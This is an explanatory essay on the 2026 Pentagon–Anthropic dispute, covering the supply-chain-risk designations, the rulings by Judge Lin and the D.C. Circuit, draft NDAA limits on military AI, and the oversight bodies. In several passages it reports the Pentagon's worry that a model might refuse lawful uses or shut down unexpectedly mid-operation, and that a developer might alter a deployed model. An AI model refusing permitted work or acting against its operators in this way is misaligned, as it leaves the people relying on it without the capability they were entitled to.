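Agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration suspended all of Anthropic's models on its AI service that day. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had partnered with Anthropic a year earlier to build a classifier for nuclear weapons work, sent the company stop-work orders.

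### The two designations

Hegseth posted the announcement on a Friday. On Monday 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memo giving the reasons, and on Tuesday Hegseth signed the formal determination. He used two similar statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, whose differences turned out to be important.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | A 2018 law for federal agencies generally |
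| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government can exclude | A supplier to national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, including as a subcontractor | A supplier of covered information technology to the agency, including as a subcontractor |
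| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Supplier's chance to respond | The statute requires none in advance | Before the determination, unless urgent national security requires immediate action |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, and an explanation to Congress | A written determination that specifies the types of exclusion allowed |
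| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

Neither statute lets the Pentagon control what a contractor does with Claude in unrelated business.

Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which meant by early September, and to extend the ban to defence contractors' work. (The D.C. Circuit dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

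Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It had to split the case because Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The other suit, before Lin, covered the Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect a large language model, and does not depend on Anthropic being treacherous. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. When testing might miss something, the buyer has to rely on the maker, so it becomes reasonable to ask what the maker wants. The maker's opinions would hardly matter if the buyer could take the product apart and check it.

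The Pentagon will also need new versions of the model, and Anthropic trains each one on principles it chose itself. Anthropic's staff might come to believe they have a moral duty to prevent some kind of attack, and they could use the next model to act on that belief.

Limits can also cause harm when everyone is honest. An integrator's engineer who isn't sure whether "autonomous warfare" includes shooting down drones may leave that function out to be safe. An officer may hesitate for the same reason, or the model may refuse. When the D.C. Circuit eventually ruled, its majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

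Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and he filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what capabilities they have. This seems to me the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's case, since it would hold even if Anthropic's intentions were excellent.

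The Pentagon also said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as the company insisted on its limits, asked for an approval role, used the talks for publicity and questioned Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. An official responsible for soldiers' lives does not need proof of sabotage before changing supplier. The Pentagon argued that not renewing Anthropic's contract would not be enough, because Claude could return as a component of another contractor's product.

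The government's response rested on a claim about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic could accept much of this and reply that it only justifies buying a different model. The company never disputed that the Pentagon could do that, and had offered to help with the transition. It objected to the official finding that it endangered national security, and to the accompanying measures.

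Anthropic also had specific answers. Claude was no more of a black box than competing models, as the government conceded. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so any danger from a future model was not urgent, and there was time to hear Anthropic's side before acting. The Pentagon also knew how it had used Claude under the two limits, and it gave Lin no reason to believe that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with a mission.

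Anthropic also pointed out that officials had threatened to compel it to supply Claude, kept using Claude for months during a war, and told Amodei that a deal was close the day after declaring his company a threat. The continued use is less damaging to the government than it looks, because an army can't replace a tool immediately and may sensibly keep a supplier it distrusts while it looks for another. Michael's email about the deal is much harder to explain. Perhaps he thought that accepting the Pentagon's terms would restore trust, but doing so would not have made the model any easier to inspect.

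Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from, among others, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. This range of support shows how widely the designation alarmed people, though it doesn't settle what the statute means.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, 27 days after the president's order, Lin blocked all three measures before her while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

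She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Her best evidence was the Pentagon's memo, in which Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. She also noted that officials had worked with the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and that nobody mentioned a designation until the dispute was in the news.

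The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking out. Lin rejected this partly because government lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared tampering "regardless of" its contractual rights. She took this to mean that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have prevented Anthropic's designation. Her other evidence doesn't depend on that inference, which seems strained to me. Hegseth had promised to designate Anthropic if it refused, and I find it hard to believe he would have done so if it had agreed.

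Lin also held that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not count as an adversary planning sabotage. The main technical concern in the memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was wrong, and the Pentagon could have learned this by asking. Lin found that the Pentagon had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

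The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. The regulations require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law requires the letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but Hegseth's did not.

The Pentagon worried that Claude could return through a subcontractor. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to an excluded company. But the rule she quoted has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, and contractors might argue that Claude is one. The Pentagon's worry was therefore more justified than she acknowledged, although Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memo.

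At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban, and decided to bar agencies permanently from carrying out the president's order. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling did not restore the government's business with Anthropic, and any agency can still end its dealings with the company by lawful means.

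### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the beginning, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Together with Lin's injunction, the ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude in their other business but not in their work for the Pentagon.

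On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. The majority relied partly on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, and said this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed.

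The majority found no retaliation. Katsas's reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rested mostly on timing. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Talks continued after Amodei's January essay, and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic's final refusal. Katsas acknowledged the insults in Hegseth's post but thought it was basically about a contract. The majority also held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards satisfied due process.

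Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that Section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she read the law as covering suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product. She argued that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

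The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the 2010 law and "any person" in the 2018 law, which suggests it wanted the later law to reach further. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. Judges often read a general phrase in that position as covering only similar things, and a published limit on autonomous weapons is not much like sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

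The majority's reading would give the Pentagon broad discretion. All major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so an official could describe almost any of them as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the precedent troubling and warned that it leaves contractors uncertain about what might get them excluded.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The courts applied different statutes, and a company that is not "an adversary" under one can still be "any person" under the other. Lin also reviewed broader measures: a ban on all commercial activity, which the government itself could not defend, and an order that reached agencies with no role in national security. Measures that broad look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much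 closer to an ordinary purchasing decision.

The rulings conflict on other points. The D.C. Circuit majority saw a dispute about an overseas operation that left the Pentagon in doubt, while Lin saw only a question from one executive and no attempt to stop anything. Lin also regarded the possibility of a harmful future model as speculation, but the majority was willing to let the Pentagon act on that possibility, particularly in wartime.

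Lin and Katsas also drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same history. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated the limits for years, so the publicity must have prompted its response. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, so the refusal must have prompted it. Both seem partly right to me. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop the company's dealings with every military contractor, or why a memo on technical risk includes complaints about the press. Lin's account explains those better.

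Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government challenged her March injunction. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, which has now ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August ruling. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

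Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are limited evidence, since appeals courts turn down most such requests.

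### The removal of Claude and the interest in Mythos

In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month, according to Constantin. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for the removal had passed at the start of September.

The government has also tried to prevent a similar dispute with other suppliers. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. This would not have changed much for Anthropic, which could do none of those things to a deployed model. It matters more for a developer such as OpenAI, which says it runs and updates its own safeguards on classified work.

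At the same time, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April the company announced a project to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the project on 17 April, and the Office of Management and Budget was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from that month that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in two courts.

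A tool for finding security flaws examines the software that the government most needs to protect, so it is odd to accept one from a suspected saboteur. An official could think Anthropic a risky supplier and still decide that Mythos was worth the risk, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain the contradiction. The discussions about Mythos were continuing as of her ruling in August.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

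Anthropic has lost nearly all of its classified Pentagon work and, with it, most of its prospects with a customer that had agreed to spend up to $200 million over two years. Several other agencies stopped using Claude within days of the president's order, although Lin's injunction later restored the company's right to work with them. When government lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, she replied that this was because of her injunction.

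The court record also contains some evidence of damage to Anthropic's business with private companies. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The record doesn't show how much of that contract Anthropic lost. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and many defence contractors considered dropping Claude or tried to.

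TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that contractors face significant compliance burdens. Suppose a company used Claude to write a tenth of the code in a logistics program it sells to the army. It may have no record of which parts Claude wrote, and the Pentagon's order doesn't make clear whether code Claude wrote last year counts as an Anthropic product. The company's safest course is to stop using Claude everywhere. If contractors did that, the Pentagon would get much of the effect of the wider ban without any legal authority for it.

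The largest figures are allegations Anthropic made while seeking an injunction. It told Lin that if the full set of measures stayed in force, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The measures were fully in force for less than a month. Reuters reports the stronger claim that the designation has already cost Anthropic billions in lost business, but the figures in Lin's ruling don't establish this.

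The government argued that the designation could not have hurt Anthropic much because the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. A company can also grow quickly while losing business it would otherwise have won. Investors were evidently not put off, as the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record.

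Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and the loss of the Pentagon's business because most of its customers were elsewhere. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might have run out of money or accepted the Pentagon's terms in the 27 days before the first injunction.

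## Laws and oversight that do not depend on the developer

Unlike a limit in a contract, a limit in a statute doesn't depend on the developer's ability to survive a dispute with its customer. It applies to every model the Pentagon uses, and officials with security clearances can check whether the Pentagon obeys it. Congress began drafting such limits in 2026, while people inside and outside the government argued about who should set them.

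### Who should draw the lines

Hegseth, Blanche and Thayer argue that decisions about military force belong to the government. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can stop paying for a war, but neither can remove Amodei. If a developer's limit left a convoy without a working defence against drones, soldiers would suffer for a decision by executives who do not answer to the public.

This argument is stronger for decisions by Congress than for decisions by the Pentagon. Congress did not vote on either Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy or Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The president's election gives the Pentagon some democratic authority, but voters can't judge classified uses they never hear about.

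Amodei argues that a developer knows where its model fails and may decline to sell it for those uses. The Pentagon can reply that a model's failure rate has to be compared with that of the alternative. For example, a model might misidentify one vehicle in fifty while an exhausted crew misidentifies one in twenty. The military knows much more than Anthropic about how its crews perform, so on this view the developer should disclose the error rate and let the customer decide.

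That is a good reply to a developer that claims to know best, but a weaker reply to one that merely doesn't want to take part. A company can be too cautious and still be entitled to refuse a sale. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on technical knowledge, so any citizen could make it.

Others think both sides are wrong to focus on contracts. Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts cannot replace proper rules for military AI. She notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged legislators to put "robust guardrails" in that year's defence bill.

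Relying on legislation is risky because Congress may act slowly or write a weak law. A contract can take effect within a month, and a developer can keep a stricter limit while Congress debates. In principle a country could have both, with the law setting a minimum and companies free to refuse more. But if the Pentagon puts an "any lawful use" clause in every contract, the law will be the only limit left, so its wording will matter a great deal.

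### The Senate panel's draft

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). The draft's AI rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the text (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

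The table summarises the main provisions. It is based on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which reproduces the Senate draft, and on the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May.

| Provision | What it bans or requires | Who may waive it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, nuclear weapons | Bans using AI for the decision to launch or detonate one | No official; another statute could make exceptions | No specific body; the defence secretary reports to Congress yearly |
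| Senate, surveillance | Bans AI surveillance of people in the United States that the Constitution does not permit, with an exception for activities that follow the law | The same | The Pentagon's privacy director assesses AI that uses protected personal data; yearly report |
| Senate, autonomous weapons | Bans lethal force by such weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | The undersecretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary chooses, reviews each system; the test office tests it; yearly report |
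| Senate, chain of command | Requires an accountable human chain of command for every use of force | No waiver clause | The secretary reports to Congress |
| House, policy update | Bans nothing; requires new policies on autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting within a year | Left to the new policies | The secretary reports to Congress twice a year through 2032 |

The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, because the exception lets the Pentagon continue any surveillance that is already legal. The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems meant to cover records bought from data brokers, but buying such records is often legal. The ban would therefore not have met Amodei's objection to lawful surveillance. The Arms Control Association notes that rival Democratic proposals had more specific protections against domestic surveillance.

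A clause near the end of the section may weaken the ban further. It limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a program for profiling protesters, with no connection to any weapon, falls outside the section. A court might reject that reading, since it would be odd for Congress to ban domestic surveillance only when it is part of a lethal attack. But few such cases reach court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who feared secret surveillance could not sue because they couldn't show that it would affect them.

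The ban on autonomous weapons is more useful, though it is much looser than Anthropic's limit. It takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, and putting that standard into a statute would stop the Pentagon from dropping it by rewriting its own policy. The draft defines two "levels" by how dangerous a malfunction would be, not by how much a person has to do. A weapon that could kill someone if it failed goes into Level 2 and needs fuller testing, but the draft does not require a person to approve each attack.

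The draft does ask for some safeguards "to the maximum extent practicable". Operators should be able to supervise and stop a weapon where its design allows. The system should also keep records of its target data, its reasoning and what the operators did, so that investigators can review an attack.

The nuclear ban is the clearest of the three, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. A president could still receive an AI-generated warning of incoming missiles and might have minutes to decide whether to believe it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that provision out.

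#### Exceptions and wartime use

No official can waive the three bans, but the Pentagon could still avoid other parts of the section. Ten categories of system are exempt from the review requirements, including mines, supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks, and cyber tools that the Pentagon reasonably judges to be non-lethal. Another exempt category is "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven might qualify because it is software that proposes targets, but the draft elsewhere expressly covers AI that helps confirm a target or decide whether to attack it. Congress would need to resolve this contradiction to ensure that Maven is reviewed.

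The section also says it should not be read as preventing "the rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis or war. This would give the Pentagon an argument for skipping reviews in wartime, even though it isn't formally a waiver. Wartime is when the Pentagon would most want to skip reviews and when mistakes would kill the most people. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, since a six-month review could leave troops without a defence against a new kind of enemy drone. A narrower clause could let the secretary postpone a review for a fixed period but require an explanation to Congress.

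#### Who would do the checking

Under the draft, the undersecretary for research and engineering would conduct the main review, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That undersecretary is Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic and whose office approves Maven to run on government networks. He would be reviewing systems that his own office promotes.

Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A developer might release half a dozen versions of a language model in that time, and the Pentagon could call each one a variant of the last. The test office could order further tests after a change, which would help if it had enough staff.

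That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, exists to test weapons independently of the people who buy them. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, to fewer than 50 people. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would ask it to ensure that autonomous weapons and targeting AI work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Without more money, the office would probably have to rely heavily on tests run by the weapons programmes.

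A more promising idea is a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems pilots use to report near misses. If an AI system selected a target that the rules of engagement prohibited, staff would have to report it even if nobody attacked the target. These reports could reveal a pattern of bad recommendations before one led to a death. But the draft doesn't give developers access, so Anthropic might never learn that its model had caused the incidents.

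Two other sections of Senate Bill 4784 deal with developers more directly. Contractors would have to give the Pentagon a detailed list of what is in their AI systems, including filters, classifiers and safety settings, and be able to update it within 48 hours. The Pentagon would then know about some restrictions in advance, though a list can't cover everything a model has learned to refuse. The Pentagon could still exclude a developer, but it would have to explain to Congress why it added models to its plans for its generative AI platform or removed them.

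### The House version and the December text

The House subcommittee took a lighter approach. Its text requires the Pentagon to write its own rules, including rules for operator intervention, record-keeping and testing, but does not require it to pause any existing programme. The House text covers targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out, more clearly than the Senate's does. It names AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target.

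The twice-yearly reports would list the systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, so Congress would learn more about individual systems than from a general statement that the Pentagon was following its policy. But the policy could be permissive, and the Pentagon could change it.

The same subcommittee wanted new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The military version of ChatGPT took about six months. Some of that delay was surely bureaucratic, but testers also need time. A 30-day target would help soldiers get better models and put pressure on the testers to finish early.

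The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate never passed the committee's draft. A motion to begin considering it failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes to pass.

Negotiators instead combined the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the Pentagon test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The Senate panel's three bans were only proposals, and negotiators may have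 changed or dropped them.

Some oversight is already law. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 included a framework for assessing AI models and a provision on waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI works and whether it is lawful, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. These duties apply no matter which developer supplied the model. But the agencies assess themselves, so the reliability of the results depends on how willing they are to find fault.

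### Who can see classified use

Several public bodies can examine the prompts, records and operations that a developer can't see, but none is responsible for enforcing a company's usage policy. But if Congress put a version of Anthropic's limits into law, these bodies would have to check compliance with it.

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records, including classified ones, and subpoena documents from contractors. The office could compare a unit's prompts with its orders and find out whether anyone had used a model to watch Americans. It can't order the unit to stop, but it can report its findings to the secretary and Congress. The secretary can block an investigation involving operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, and Congress must be told when he does.

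President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The office still showed some independence in December 2025, when it published a report criticising Secretary Hegseth for sending sensitive information about planned strikes from his personal phone. But an inspector general who expects to be dismissed for criticising the secretary may choose safer subjects.

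Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise commanders on whether a planned attack is lawful and can ask how an AI system selected a target. They can object before anyone fires, whereas an inspector general usually gets involved months later. The commander may reject their advice, but will then find it harder to claim ignorance if the attack turns out to be a crime.

Federal law protects the independence of each service's top lawyer. Hegseth nevertheless removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. No public evidence shows that this changed legal advice about AI, but junior lawyers may conclude that objecting would hurt their careers. Even an independent lawyer may have too little time to check each target at the pace Maven allows.

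Congressional committees are the most powerful overseers, but they often have the least information. The armed services committees can call witnesses, subpoena records and cut a programme's budget. The intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But members can't ask good questions about a system they have never heard of, and relatively few of their staff have access to the most secret programmes. Members can also be reluctant to challenge a president from their own party. The Pentagon can delay giving them information, as it did with its findings on the Minab school strike.

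Legislators have become more willing to use their control over funding. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes both chambers' bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon, and writes that the Senate's version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Senate Bill 4784 has two sections limiting travel money for the undersecretary for research and engineering. Restricting travel is a mild punishment, but Congress can agree on it far more easily than on cutting off a weapon in wartime.

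The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly meets in secret, approves wiretaps inside the United States and reviews the rules for some larger surveillance programmes. Because it can refuse permission, it has more direct control than an inspector general. But an agency doesn't need the court's approval to buy location records, so the court may never hear about a model that analyses them.

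The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, can examine classified counterterrorism programmes and publish its conclusions. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to issue official reports. The Pentagon has its own privacy and intelligence-oversight officials, who know the systems better than most outsiders but work for the department they are supposed to oversee.

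These bodies have much better access than a developer does, and a government can't retaliate against them by cancelling a contract, as it can when a developer enforces a limit. But the president or the defence secretary can remove many of the people who run them, so an official who enforces a limit may lose their job.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Constantin notes that a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to. The Act can still apply if a government uses a military system for ordinary policing. National law, international law and each country's parliamentary requirements govern secret or battlefield work. European governments that use American models also depend partly on American decisions. Rosen warned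 that removing Claude could cause legal and operational problems for allies that had built it into shared systems, and that Britain was exposed through Palantir.

### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can object to a contract before a model reaches the customer, and they sometimes succeed, as Google's did over Project Maven. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in 2026, but the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, and OpenAI and Google continued to supply the Pentagon.

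An engineer with a security clearance may be the developer's only employee who sees how the military uses its model. If the engineer sees something illegal, they can report it to an inspector general or, through the proper channels, to the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law protects many contractor employees from retaliation for such reports. But if the use is lawful and breaks only the developer's usage policy, the engineer may have no clear protection for reporting it.
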